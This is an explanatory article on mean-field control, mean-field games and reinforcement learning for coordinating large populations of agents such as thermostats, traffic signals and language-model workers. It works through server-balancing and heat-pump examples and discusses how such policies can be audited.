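# Learned coordination policies for large populations of AI agents, and how they can be audited

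## What it means to run many agents on one policy

A coordination policy is a rule that directs many interacting decision makers, such as household heaters on one power grid, traffic signals in one city, or copies of a language model working on one task. Engineers can write the rule by hand or have a computer find it through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score. Using a single rule for all agents is attractive because the effort of finding it does not have to grow with the number of agents. It is also risky because every agent shares any flaw in the rule.

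### Agents, states and policies

An *agent* is something that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as an electric heater with a thermostat. The heater's *state* is whatever about its situation affects what happens next. Here that is the room's temperature, which a coarse model might reduce to cold, comfortable and warm. Its *actions* are to switch on and to switch off. A *reward* is a number that scores each moment, say one point for a comfortable room minus the price of the electricity. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or the probabilities of the actions, for everything the agent may observe. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually discounting future rewards by multiplying a reward n steps ahead by γ^n, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

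A thermostat is a *feedback policy* because its action depends on the current state, whereas a timer that runs the heater from six to eight every morning follows a fixed schedule. The timer needs no sensor and is perfectly predictable, but it can't adjust to the temperature, so it heats the room on a mild morning and leaves it cold on a freezing afternoon.

When thousands of heaters on the same grid follow one policy, it has effects that nobody could observe in a single room. S&P Global (2022) reported on a Cornell study that used data from 2,200 New York customers of the thermostat company ecobee. The study found that smart thermostats can raise demand all at once by warming homes before people wake up, at an hour when renewable power is scarce.

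Agents that share a policy can still act in unison when each one responds to feedback from its own surroundings. *Safe Protocols for Generating Power Pulses with Heterogeneous Populations* (2012) describes a simulated population of thermostat-controlled cooling units that together drew a steady 60 megawatts. A common command switched all of them off for ten minutes, and many rooms warmed past their upper temperature limit. When the command ended, the thermostats followed their rules and switched on far more units than usual at the same time, which pushed the load past 100 megawatts.

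### Counting agents instead of naming them

Suppose a planner wanted a table of the best action for every heater in every circumstance. The table would need a row for each *joint state*, which lists the state of each heater by name. With three states each, 100 heaters have 3^100 joint states, about 5 × 10^47, which is more rows than any computer can store. Joint actions multiply in the same way, so switching 100 heaters on or off allows 2^100 combinations. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026) gives the general count as k^N for N agents with k actions each. It adds that neural networks can reduce the storage, but that learning coordinated behaviour may still take a great deal of data and computation.

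The planner doesn't need most of that detail if the heaters are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping any two of them would not change how the system behaves. It needs only the number of rooms that are cold, comfortable and warm. The number of ways to spread N agents over S states is the binomial coefficient C(N + S − 1, S − 1), which for 100 heaters and three states is 102 × 101 / 2, or 5,151. One such count (34 cold, 33 comfortable, 33 warm) covers about 4 × 10^45 joint states. *Breaking the Curse of Many Agents* (2020) proves that, with exchangeable agents, the value of the best policy depends on the joint state only through the share of agents in each individual state, so the counts keep all the information needed to determine that value.

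A thousand heaters have 501,501 possible head counts, which is manageable. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) extends the idea to agents that observe only part of what is going on, and proves that the computation required grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the number of agents. The theorem holds when the number of groups of interchangeable agents, the sets of actions and observations, and the number of time steps are all fixed.

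The number of head counts stays small only under those conditions. With ten temperature bands instead of three, 100 heaters have about 4 trillion head counts. With three bands but two heater models, 50 of each, the planner has to count each model separately, and the total rises from 5,151 to about 1.76 million. If no two heaters are alike, the total returns to 3^100. Much of the theory therefore assumes that agents are exchangeable, and also that the population is infinitely large. It replaces the head counts with the *population distribution*, the share of agents in each state, and treats that distribution as the state of a new decision problem.

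### Who observes and who decides

"One policy" can mean several different arrangements. They differ in where the information sits and in who has the last word on each action.

| Arrangement | Who observes what | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Shared policy run locally | Each agent observes its own surroundings | Each agent, by applying the common rule |
| Planner with the population distribution | The planner observes the share of agents in each state | The planner picks the rule for the whole population, and the agents carry it out |
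| Orchestrator | The orchestrator observes the request and what the working agents report back | The orchestrator decides who does which task and when the work ends; each worker decides how to do its own part |
| Planner limited to incentives or information | The planner observes how the population behaves; each agent observes its own situation plus a price or a message | Each agent, for its own benefit |

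In *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026), every junction uses the same policy, a neural network that takes in that junction's own readings and outputs one number to tune its signal controller. During training, a second network scores these choices and also receives aggregate information from the other junctions. In operation, the scoring network is removed and each junction uses only its own readings. According to *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026), the driving simulators GIGAFLOW and GPUDrive also train a single policy that controls all the vehicles in a scenario.

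Agents that share a policy can still act differently if their circumstances differ. Two junctions with different queues, for example, get different outputs from the same neural network. Agents in identical circumstances are harder to coordinate. If 100 rooms are all cold and the grid can carry about 50 heaters, a deterministic rule switches on all of them or none. A rule that switches each heater on independently with probability one half turns on about 50, typically within five or so, without any communication between heaters. Randomness in a shared policy can thus help agents coordinate, and an auditor who treats it as noise will misread the rule.

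A planner that observes the population distribution can improve on the coin toss. If 70 rooms are cold, it can set the probability at 5/7 and again get about 50 heaters running. All the heaters still follow one rule. The planner adds information, but this requires a communication channel from the population to the planner and back.

Orchestrators are used in systems of language-model agents, programs in which a language model plans steps and uses software tools. *InconLens* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a central orchestrator splits the user's request into intermediate goals, assigns subtasks to specialised workers, follows their progress, and decides whether to continue, change strategy or finish. Counting the workers is of little help because they are deliberately specialised, and their number can also vary. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through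 Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) lists five decisions that an orchestrator makes: when to create a sub-agent, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. Some developers now train orchestrators to make such decisions. Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, reports up to 300 sub-agents under one such orchestrator; Zhang treats this figure as the company's own, not as an independent result.

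*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares a single agent with independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams of agents, in 260 configurations over six benchmarks, with the same tools, prompts and computing budget. Errors tended to spread further in teams without central verification. Coordination helped less when a single agent was already good at the task, and its overhead appeared to hurt work that relied heavily on tools. The case for an orchestrator therefore depends on the task, and the evidence is stronger for having results checked than for adding more agents.

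The weakest planner cannot give orders at all, but it can still influence agents. A road authority can change what drivers want by charging tolls. In *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025) left the rewards of their simulated drivers alone and changed only what the drivers observed while learning, which was enough to steer them to the best outcome for the group. A planner with little authority can also do damage. Simulations in *Load Synchronization and Sustained Oscillations Induced by Transactive Control* (2017), where appliances such as air conditioners respond to a broadcast electricity price, suggest that sharp price changes and too little variety among users' bids can synchronize the appliances and make the power load oscillate.

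### One objective or many

None of these arrangements determines whose interests the policy serves. In *mean-field control*, one decision maker chooses a policy for an infinitely large population to optimise a common objective, accounting for the policy's effect on the whole population. In a *mean-field game*, each agent optimises for itself and takes the population's behaviour as given. It can do so because a change in one agent's policy leaves the population's path unchanged, as *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (2026) explains. The game is in equilibrium when the best policy against the population's behaviour also produces that behaviour.

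*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example that can be solved by hand. Each driver in a crowd chooses between two roads. Road A takes time m, where m is the share of drivers on it, and road B always takes time 1.

- Game: road A is faster whenever m is below 1, so everyone takes it and everyone's trip lasts 1.
- Control: a planner minimises the average, m × m + (1 − m) × 1, which gives m = 1/2 and an average trip of 0.75.

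The two answers differ because a driver considering road A counts only their own travel time, m. The planner also counts the delay that each extra driver causes for everyone already there, which brings the marginal cost to 2m, so the planner stops adding drivers to the road when 2m reaches 1. The *price of anarchy* is the cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest cost a planner could achieve. In this example it is 1/0.75, or 4/3, and Carissimo and colleagues note that no network can do worse than this if travel times rise linearly with traffic. *Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games* (2018) extends the measure from routing problems to mean-field games.

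Drivers who choose their own routes would not keep to the planner's solution. At m = 1/2, travel time is 1 on road B and 0.5 on road A, so any driver on B would gain by switching. The same problem can arise when travel times are equal. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) uses a network with two ordinary routes and a shortcut between them. If half the drivers take each ordinary route, everyone's travel time is 1.5, but a single driver who switches to the shortcut cuts theirs to 1. In equilibrium everyone takes the shortcut, and travel time rises to 2. A planner therefore needs either the authority to fix the policy or a way to change what the agents want or know.

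Control and game can both end in a single shared policy. In the two-road example, the game yields "take road A" and control yields "take road A with probability one half", and in either case every vehicle carries the same rule. Running a fleet on one policy is therefore no evidence that the policy serves the fleet as a whole, so an auditor has to know what objective the designers optimised.

### Reading, checking and tracing

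An audit of a coordination policy can involve three separate acts. *Reading* means understanding which action the policy gives in which circumstances. *Checking* means establishing, by proof or by test, that the policy has a stated property, such as keeping total load under a limit. *Tracing* means using records to work out why the agents acted as they did on a particular occasion. A policy that passes one of these may not pass the others.

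The thermostats show why reading one agent's policy may not be enough to check a property of the whole population. Each thermostat starts cooling above one temperature and stops below another, which is about as readable as a policy can be. Yet nobody could deduce the surge past 100 megawatts from that rule alone, because the surge depends on how temperatures are spread across the population when the command ends.

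Checking a policy also has limits. *Efficient Desynchronization of Thermostatically Controlled Loads* (Bendtsen and Sridharan, 2013) describes a rule designed to damp such surges without central management or communication between units. The paper proves that a population of identical units falls out of step, as intended. For populations of differing units, as on real streets, it offers encouraging simulations but no proof. A proof also may not explain how a policy works, since one can show that a neural network's outputs never exceed a bound without being able to state the rule the network follows.

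Tracing a failure requires records of the run, which neither a readable rule nor a proof supplies. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) treats a run by a team of language-model agents as a sequence of steps, with a record of which agent acted at each step, and defines the task as finding the agent and step responsible for a failure. This is hard even with the records. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) describes the task as subtle and labor-intensive for people, so its experiments use language models to analyze the logs instead.

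Finally, good records alone are not a sufficient check. Garrido-Merchán simulates a population that learns to play rock-paper-scissors, starting from 40 per cent rock, 35 per cent paper and 25 per cent scissors. The mix of strategies circles the balanced one forever and never settles. Because the game is symmetric and one player's gain is another's loss, the average score stays at zero, so a log of scores looks the same as one from a population that has finished learning. Telling the two apart requires another measurement, such as how much an opponent could gain by playing the best reply. Even a log of every relevant quantity would cover only the situations that arose. For 100 heaters, those are a tiny fraction of the 3^100 possible situations, and a single unrecorded one could be enough to cause a blackout.

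## Controlling a population through its distribution

Mean-field control has a single decision maker, so standard methods can solve it once the population distribution is treated as the state. The solution is exact only for infinitely many agents. How well it works for a real population depends on the number of agents and on whether the system dampens or magnifies small errors.

An example shows the method and its error. Many identical agents each send their work to one of two servers, A or B. Currently 60 per cent of them use A, and the planner wants an even split.

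### The distribution as the state

The state of the planner's problem is m, the share of agents on server A. The rest are on B, so m describes the whole population distribution.

The planner's action is a rule that sets the probability of moving for agents in every state, p for those on A and q for those on B. If m is above 0.5, the planner must move the surplus, m − 0.5, from A to B to reach an even split. It therefore sets q to 0 and p to the surplus as a fraction of the agents on A, (m − 0.5)/m, which is 1/6 when m = 0.6. If A has too few agents, the planner sets p to 0 and q to (0.5 − m)/(1 − m). The two formulas form a feedback policy because together they give a rule for any m.

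The next share on A consists of the agents who stay there and those who arrive:

m′ = m(1 − p) + (1 − m)q

With m = 0.6, p = 1/6 and q = 0, this gives 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5. Each agent still decides by a random draw, but the equation is deterministic because in an infinite population exactly one sixth of the agents on A draw "move".

Mathematicians call this step *lifting*. It replaces a problem about individual agents with one about distributions. Carmona and Laurière write the planner's action slightly differently, as the share of agents in each combination of state and action. In the two-server example, 50 per cent of agents are on A and stay, 10 per cent are on A and move, and 40 per cent are on B and stay. The shares for each server must add up to the share of agents there now. Dividing the 10 per cent that move by the 60 per cent on A gives back the probability of 1/6.

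The same construction works with more states. In Carmona and Laurière's running example, each computer in a network is either defended or undefended, and either infected or susceptible. The planner's state is the share of computers of each of these four kinds, and its action is the probability, for each kind, that a computer requests a change in protection. At each step, every defended computer adds to the cost, and so does every infected one. A computer's chance of infection can depend on how many others are infected, so the map from one distribution to the next is more complicated than it is for the servers.

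### Choosing the rule by dynamic programming

If moving agents carries no penalty, the planner should go straight to the even split. Suppose instead that each step incurs a penalty of (m − 0.5)² for the imbalance, plus 0.4 times the share of agents that move, and that the discount factor γ is 0.8. The planner now has to weigh the penalty for moving agents today against the penalties for leaving the servers unbalanced on later steps.

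| Plan, starting from 60 per cent on A | Imbalance now | Moves now | All later steps, discounted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move nobody | 0.01 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Go to 50 per cent | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Go to 55 per cent and stop | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The best plan is to stop at 55 per cent, because moving more agents would do more harm than good. Each agent on A now moves with probability 0.05/0.6, or 1/12, half the earlier figure.

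Dynamic programming finds such plans systematically. Let J(m) be the lowest total cost that the planner can achieve from state m. The total is the cost of the present step plus the discounted cost of continuing from wherever that step leads, which gives the *Bellman equation*:

J(m) = minimum over p and q of [ cost of this step + γ J(m′) ]

The unknown function J appears on both sides of the equation. A computer can solve for J by starting from any guess, calculating the right-hand side, using the result as the next guess, and repeating. Each pass multiplies the largest difference between any two guesses by at most γ, so every starting guess leads towards the same solution. With γ = 0.8, 21 passes remove more than 99 per cent of the initial error.

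Carmona and Laurière prove that this works for the lifted problem when the dynamics and costs are continuous and satisfy mild technical conditions. If the sets of individual states and actions are also compact (roughly, closed and bounded), there is an optimal policy that uses the same function of the distribution at every step. The planner doesn't need to choose this policy at random, although the policy may have agents act at random, as it does here.

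Lifting does not always make a problem smaller. A hundred agents on two servers have only 101 possible head counts, whereas m can take any value between 0 and 1. Lifting helps when there are many agents and several states, because there can then be trillions of possible head counts while the distribution is still a short list of shares. Even then, no table can hold every possible distribution, so the planner has to approximate J or learn a policy from simulation, except in special cases such as linear dynamics with quadratic costs.

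### Shocks that hit every agent

The agents' random draws average out because they are independent. A *common noise* is a random event that affects all agents together, so it does not average out however many agents there are. Suppose that at each step a faulty update sends a tenth of all agents from one server to the other, with either direction equally likely. A balanced population of any size then jumps to 60 or 40 per cent on A.

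The Bellman equation needs only a small change to average the future cost over the possible common shocks. The planner's policy has to change more, because a timetable fixed in advance may no longer be enough. Without common noise, the path of an infinite population is completely predictable, so the planner could write down a timetable ("probability 1/6 at the first step, then zero") and do just as well without observing the population again. With common noise, nobody can know in advance which server will have too many agents.

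If every agent picks a server by tossing a fair coin at each step, the population returns to an even split after any shock, without anyone observing m. But half of all agents then change servers at every step, whereas a planner that observes m has to move only a tenth of all agents. The best timetable limited to that many moves has every agent move with probability 1/10, which reduces the imbalance only from ten percentage points to eight. Restoring the balance with few moves therefore requires feedback on the distribution.

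A planner could work out the population's distribution from a log of all past shocks instead of measuring it. Carmona and Laurière call a policy *open-loop* if it may use the entire history of random events, and *closed-loop* if it uses only the agent's current state, the current distribution and any random choice the planner has just made for everyone. They prove that for every open-loop policy there is a closed-loop policy with the same value. The planner therefore gains nothing from the longer history, and an auditor can concentrate on policies with far fewer inputs.

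*Limit theory for mean-field control problems with common noise adapted controls* (2025) studies, in continuous time, a planner whose commands may depend on the common noise (the random shocks that all agents share) but not on what happens to any individual agent. It aims to prove that the problem with finitely many agents converges to the problem with infinitely many, and to establish how fast.

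A planner can also create common noise itself, for example by choosing at random between two rules and sending the chosen one to every agent, so that the whole population follows the same draw. Carmona and Laurière include this shared randomness in their model because it helps a learning planner try distributions it would otherwise never encounter.

### A hundred agents instead of infinitely many

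Now suppose there are 100 agents, and each of the 60 on server A moves with probability 1/6. The number that move follows a binomial distribution with mean 60 × 1/6 = 10, as the infinite model predicts, and standard deviation √(60 × 1/6 × 5/6), or about 2.9. Server A therefore typically ends up with between 47 and 53 agents instead of exactly 50.

With 10,000 agents, 6,000 of them on A, the mean is 1,000 and the standard deviation about 29. The miss is ten times as large as a number of agents but only a tenth as large as a share of the population, 0.29 percentage points instead of 2.9. In general, the number of movers has variance N × m × p × (1 − p). Dividing its square root by N gives the standard deviation of the share:

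√(m p (1 − p) / N) = √(1/12) / √N ≈ 0.29/√N

This is the *1/√N error* that appears throughout the theory. Cutting it by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many agents.

How much the error matters depends on the objective. If the loss is the size of the imbalance, its expected value also shrinks like 1/√N. If the loss is the square of the imbalance, its expected value is 1/(12N), or about 0.0008 for 100 agents, compared with 0.01 before any agent moved. A strict limit on a server's load is more demanding, because a safety check has to allow for unusually large errors as well as the average one.

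With a finite population, the planner has a reason to keep observing even when there is no common noise. Suppose the first step leaves 53 agents on A. The timetable that was perfect for an infinite population has no further moves, so the three extra agents stay there permanently. Under the feedback policy, which responds to the observed 53 per cent, each agent on A moves with probability 0.03/0.53. This brings the expected number on A back to 50, with a standard deviation of 1.7.

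A planner that can address agents by name could avoid the error by ordering ten particular agents to move. No shared rule based on independent draws can match that. If two agents are both on A, for example, a shared rule that has each move with probability one half splits them evenly only half the time, while a planner that orders one of them to move succeeds every time.

### The finite-population guarantee

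The servers are simple enough to work out by hand. For more complicated systems, *Quantitative propagation of chaos for mean field Markov decision process* (Motte and Pham, 2022) proves a general bound that allows for common noise, or shocks that all the agents share. "Propagation of chaos", a term from statistical physics, means that agents become independent of one another, apart from these shocks, as the population grows.

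Let V_N be the best discounted average reward that N agents can achieve, and V the best that an infinite population can achieve from the same initial distribution. Motte and Pham show that

|V_N − V| ≤ C × (M_N)^κ

where C does not depend on N. The quantity M_N is a sampling error. It is the average distance between a distribution of states and actions and a sample of N independent agents from it, for whichever distribution makes that distance largest. If there are finitely many states and actions, as with the servers, M_N shrinks like 1/√N. If they vary continuously in three or more dimensions, M_N shrinks only like N^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions. In six dimensions, halving M_N takes 64 times as many agents.

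The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- All agents have the same dynamics and the same reward function, and they affect one another only through the distribution of states and actions.
- Apart from the common noise, each agent's random shocks are independent of everyone else's.
- The sets of states and actions are compact, and future rewards are discounted.
- Small changes have limited effects. If an agent's state, its action or the population distribution changes a little, its reward and its expected next state change at most in proportion. Mathematicians call this *Lipschitz continuity*.

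The planner in the finite problem may use every agent's full history and give each agent a different rule, so the comparison includes the planner that picks ten agents by name. Earlier work by the same two researchers required all agents to use the same rule, which let them follow each agent in the two models side by side. Their new proof instead compares the Bellman equations of the two problems. Each equation has exactly one solution, and if the equations are close, so are the solutions.

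Motte and Pham's most important result for practice is a proof that a planner can solve the infinite problem and apply its feedback policy to N real agents, using their actual distribution as the input. The loss compared with the best possible policy for those N agents is at most of the same order, (M_N)^κ, plus any error made in solving the infinite problem.

The guarantee is weak when the exponent κ is small. Let K be the factor of proportionality for an agent's next state. If 2K is at most 1, κ equals 1. Otherwise κ is the smaller of 1 and |ln γ| / ln(2K), so it falls when the dynamics are more sensitive or the planner gives more weight to the distant future. The formula can be understood by following an error of size M_N that grows by a factor of 2K at every step. The error eventually reaches its maximum size, but by then discounting has reduced the weight of that step to (M_N)^κ.

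For the two servers, K is 1, because two agents on different servers remain equally far apart if both stay put. With γ = 0.8, κ is about 0.32, and halving the bound takes about 74 times as many agents. With γ = 0.99, it takes more than 10^41 times as many. The direct calculation gave a factor of at most four. The bound is correct but far too loose here because it must hold for every system with the same K, including those that magnify errors, whereas a feedback policy on two servers corrects errors.

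Other results for control are sharper but cover fewer cases. Carmona and Laurière cite a theorem for finitely many states and actions without common noise, in which a policy's value in the finite model differs from its value in the infinite model by order 1/√N. In continuous time, Motte and Pham report rates from earlier work of 1/√N for finitely many states, and of 1/N under the strong condition that the equation for the infinite problem has a smooth solution. *Non-Exchangeable Mean Field Markov Decision Processes with common noise* (2026) covers a more general case, deriving a bound of the same kind for agents that are not interchangeable.

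### How small errors can grow

The infinite model can fail to be useful even when agents are exchangeable and N is large. Suppose agents choose between two servers, and each server becomes more attractive as more agents use it, perhaps because it has already stored the answers to common requests. Suppose also that any deviation from an even split becomes five times as large in the next round. An infinite population that starts at exactly 50 per cent stays there. But if 10,000 agents each pick a server at random, the split is typically off by half a percentage point. The deviation grows to 2.5 points, then 12.5, and in the third round all the agents end up on one server. A million agents start ten times closer to an even split, but they too all end up on one server by the fifth round.

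In *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, Yardim, Goldman and He (2024) analyse this effect for mean-field games, in which each agent pursues its own reward. They take the equilibrium policy of the infinite game, give it to all N agents, and ask how much a single agent could gain by switching to a different policy. This gain is the policy's *exploitability*, which is zero in an exact equilibrium.

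For a game that lasts H steps, they show that the exploitability is at most of order

H² × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) / √N

where L is the most by which one step can stretch the distance between two population distributions. If L is below 1, the sum stays bounded however long the game lasts. If L is 1, the sum equals H and the bound is H³/√N. If L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the horizon.

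Yardim and colleagues also construct a game to show that the problem is real and not just the result of an overly cautious upper bound. Half the agents start on the left and half on the right. They choose between two actions and then land on the left or the right again. The chance of landing on the left rises steeply once more than half the agents are already there. In the infinite game, the only equilibrium is to choose between the actions at random, and the population is evenly split every time the agents return. With N agents, the split is off by at least about 1/√N with probability at least one in ten, and the deviation multiplies in every round. After a number of steps of order log N, all the agents are on the same side. An agent following the equilibrium policy then keeps missing out on rewards, and its total loss grows in proportion to H.

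The infinite game's equilibrium is therefore uninformative about this finite game unless N is at least of order 2^H. Ignoring the constant factor, that is about a million agents for 20 steps and about a trillion for 40. Yardim and colleagues remark that their proof points to a different policy, the same at every step, whose exploitability per step is small when the game is long, but the infinite model doesn't lead to that policy.

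This worst case cannot occur if the dynamics are *non-expansive*, meaning that, under any fixed policy, one step never moves two population distributions further apart. Random errors then add up over time instead of multiplying. Under this condition, Yardim and colleagues prove that the exploitability of *stationary* equilibria, in which the population distribution stays the same from step to step, is at most of order (1 − γ)^(−3)/√N. This bound shrinks with N as fast as in the coin-tossing example, but the factor (1 − γ)^(−3) is 125 for γ = 0.8 and a million for γ = 0.99.

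Dynamics are always non-expansive when an agent's transitions do not depend on what the others do, as many papers on finite-horizon games assume. The original two-server example also satisfies this assumption, because an agent that decides to move always arrives. Without non-expansive dynamics, some stationary games have exploitability at least of order N^(−log₂(1/γ)) for any γ between about 0.71 and 1. For γ = 0.8, halving that bound takes about nine times as many agents instead of four, and the rate worsens as γ approaches 1.

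Expansive dynamics also make the infinite game hard to solve. Yardim and colleagues prove that just finding a distribution that stays constant under a given policy can be as hard as finding an equilibrium of a general two-player game, a problem with no known fast algorithm.

### What this means for a planner

The 2^H result applies to equilibria, not control. Exploitability measures what one self-interested agent could gain by deviating, which does not matter to a planner whose agents follow the rule they are given. The planner's loss is the difference in the common objective, for which Yardim and colleagues prove no lower bound.

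The growth of deviations, however, comes from the dynamics, not from selfishness. A planner whose agents herd in this way would also mispredict where they will be in ten steps. How much this error worsens the planner's result depends on the objective and on whether the planner's actions can counter the drift. The actions could not counter it in the constructed game, because an agent's action does not affect which side it lands on. But a planner of the two servers could send agents back as soon as one server had too many.

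Researchers have proved upper bounds for control that allow for such growth. The small exponent κ in Motte and Pham's bound is one such allowance. Another appears in *Mean-Field Control with a Common Hidden State under Decentralized Observations* (Bayraktar and Kara, 2026), where the agents share one objective but know much less. For example, server A might have a true condition that nobody can see. Each agent observes only its own response times, remembers them and its own past choices, and exchanges no messages with the others. The agents' choices affect the server's condition only through the share of agents making each choice.

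Bayraktar and Kara prove that the lowest costs in the finite and infinite problems differ by at most a sum of terms M_t/√N, one for each time step t. (M_t is not the sampling error M_N above.) The error thus falls like 1/√N, at least when the action is a single number, but M_t grows exponentially with the length of the policy's memory. K_f is the sensitivity of the next hidden state to the present one and to the agents' choices, and K_O is the sensitivity of the observations to the hidden state. When K_f is below 1, each extra step of memory multiplies the leading term by 1 + K_O K_f/(1 − K_f), which equals 2 if K_f = 1/2 and K_O = 1. In that case, keeping the bound constant takes four times as many agents for each extra step, and about a million times as many for ten extra steps.

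Memory has this effect because it carries early errors into later choices. If chance makes the finite population's choices differ slightly from the predicted shares, the hidden state changes slightly, and so do all the agents' later observations. When agents remember those observations, every subsequent choice is affected, which disturbs the hidden state again. Bayraktar and Kara give only an upper bound, so the true error may grow much more slowly than exponentially.

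They do show that one shared policy is nearly optimal. If every agent applies the optimal policy for the infinite population to its own observations, the cost exceeds the best achievable by at most twice the same sum. In a small team, different policies for different agents can be strictly better, as with the two agents on server A. In the infinite problem, agents may need to randomise their actions, but they gain nothing from also drawing their whole policy at random at the start.

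The search for a policy also becomes simpler, since the planner looks for one policy instead of N. But Bayraktar and Kara note that their version of dynamic programming is still not directly tractable, because each step requires searching over all the ways of responding to a history of observations. They suggest limiting the agents to a short memory or to policies with a fixed number of adjustable parameters.

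## Learning the policy from simulation

The calculations for the two servers used a known formula for the next population distribution. A learning algorithm doesn't need the formula if it has a simulator, a program that takes a rule for the agents and returns where they end up and the resulting cost. The algorithm tries many rules and gradually improves its policy. The policy may be a table, a formula with a few adjustable numbers, or a neural network, and this choice largely determines how much simulation the algorithm needs and how much anyone can prove about the result.

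### What the learner is given

Carmona and Laurière work with two kinds of simulator. A *mean-field simulator* computes how an infinite population evolves. If 60 per cent of the agents are on server A and each of them leaves with probability 1/6, the simulator gives a new share of exactly 50 per cent. A *population simulator* makes a random draw for each of N agents and counts where they end up, so server A might have 47 per cent of the agents on one run and 52 per cent on the next. Every result is noisy, but the programmer only has to describe one agent and copy it, and a population simulator is often the only practical option when an agent's state has many dimensions.

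Algorithms that learn only from the simulator's output are called *model-free*. The term can mislead, because somebody still had to write the simulator. If the simulator leaves out something important, such as a delay before agents respond, the policy will be optimal for the wrong system. The convergence theorems below apply to the simulated population, so they don't rule out this kind of error.

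### Q-learning on a grid of distributions

Q-learning builds a table whose entries, Q(m, rule), estimate the total discounted cost of applying a rule at distribution m and acting optimally afterwards. Once the table is accurate, the planner looks up the current distribution and picks the rule with the lowest entry.

The table starts at zero. For each update, the algorithm chooses a distribution and a rule, asks the simulator for the cost and the next distribution m′, and adjusts one entry:

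new Q(m, rule) = (1 − η) × old Q(m, rule) + η × [ cost + γ × lowest Q at m′ ]

The learning rate η is between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the algorithm revisits the entry. The bracket is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, with one simulated outcome in place of the average over all possible common shocks, because repeated updates average the simulated outcomes.

To keep the table finite, Carmona and Laurière restrict both m and the probabilities in the rule to grids, and round each new distribution to the nearest grid point. For the two servers, steps of 0.05 give 21 distributions and 21 × 21 rules (one value for p and one for q), so the table has 9,261 entries.

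Rounding can make the predicted cost too low in this example. The costs are as before, (m − 0.5)² for the imbalance and 0.4 times the share of agents that move, with γ = 0.8. Suppose that at m = 0.6 each agent on A moves with probability 0.05. Only 3 per cent of all agents move, which leaves 57 per cent on A, but the algorithm rounds this to 55. It therefore counts the cost of moving 3 per cent of agents but the benefit of moving 5 per cent. As a result, it chooses this rule and predicts a total cost of 0.032, below the true minimum of 0.04. When the planner applies the policy to an infinite population without rounding, the share on A stays at 57 per cent and the total cost is 0.0416. The policy is only 4 per cent worse than the best one, but its predicted cost is too low by almost a quarter.

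A finer grid reduces such errors. Carmona and Laurière prove that, after enough updates, every entry is very likely to be within a chosen tolerance of the true value, plus a multiple of the grid spacing. The theorem has these conditions:

- Costs are bounded.
- A small change in the distribution or the rule changes the cost, the expected next distribution and the optimal total cost at most in proportion.
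- The algorithm returns to every entry of the table within a fixed number of updates, T.

The condition on the optimal total cost follows from the other conditions if γL is below 1, where L measures how much one step can magnify a small difference in the distribution or the rule. Dynamics that magnify errors can therefore interfere with learning as well as with the finite-population guarantee.

The condition on T is easy to meet if the simulator can start from any distribution, because the algorithm can then work through the table in order, but it is harder to meet on a single continuous run. The usual way to explore is to give the whole population one rule at a time, mostly the one that currently looks best but sometimes a random one. This tests promising rules more often, but doesn't by itself ensure that the run reaches every grid point.

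The method's main weakness is the size of the table. A grid with 20 steps has the same points as the list of head counts for 20 agents, so the number of distributions is again a binomial coefficient, C(20 + S − 1, S − 1) for S states. The number of rules grows too. If each agent has two actions, the totals are:

| States per agent | Distributions on the grid | Table entries if agents in the same state all act alike | Table entries if agents act with probabilities in steps of 0.05 |
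|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 84 | 9,261 |
| 4 | 1,771 | 28,336 | 344 million |
| 10 | about 10 million | about 10 billion | about 1.7 × 10^20 |

Carmona and Laurière's cybersecurity network has four kinds of computer and two actions, which gives it the dimensions of the middle row. The smaller table would fit easily on a laptop, but filling it accurately could take a long time. The number of updates in the theorem grows faster than the fourth power of T, and T is at least the number of entries. Ignoring constant factors, the theorem's figure for the smaller table is more than 10^17 updates. This is a worst-case figure and may be far too pessimistic. But even a single pass over the larger table takes 344 million simulated steps.

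### Two numbers for a linear population

In some problems, theory gives the form of the best policy, so the learner only has to find a few numbers. In the *linear-quadratic model*, an agent's next state is a linear function of states and actions, and costs are quadratic.

Suppose heat pumps keep thousands of rooms near a target temperature. Let x be the number of degrees by which a room is too warm, and a the change its heat pump makes. Then

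x′ = x + a + common shock + individual shock

The weather is a common shock, and an open window is an individual one. The general model multiplies x and a by constants or matrices and includes the effect of the average state and the average action on every agent.

Let m and ā be the averages of x and the action a over all rooms. At each step, the planner incurs a penalty equal to the average of 3x² + 4a² over all rooms, plus 14ā². The last term raises the penalty when the heat pumps all work in the same direction at once, which strains the grid.

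The problem becomes simple when the planner treats the mean m separately from each room's deviation from it, y = x − m. In an infinite population the individual shocks average out, which gives

m′ = m + ā + common shock

y′ = y + (a − ā) + individual shock

The costs separate too. The average of x² equals m² plus the average of y², because the deviations average zero and the cross term vanishes. The same holds for the actions. The planner is left with two independent problems, one with cost 3y² + 4(a − ā)² and one with cost 3m² + 18ā². Each has a linear solution, and together they give

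a = −K(x − m) − L m

With γ = 0.8, K is 1/2 and L is 1/4. If a room is 3 degrees too warm and the average room is 2 degrees too warm, the heat pump lowers the temperature by 0.5 × (3 − 2) + 0.25 × 2 = 1 degree. The heat pump corrects the shared error more slowly because all the heat pumps have to act together to correct it.

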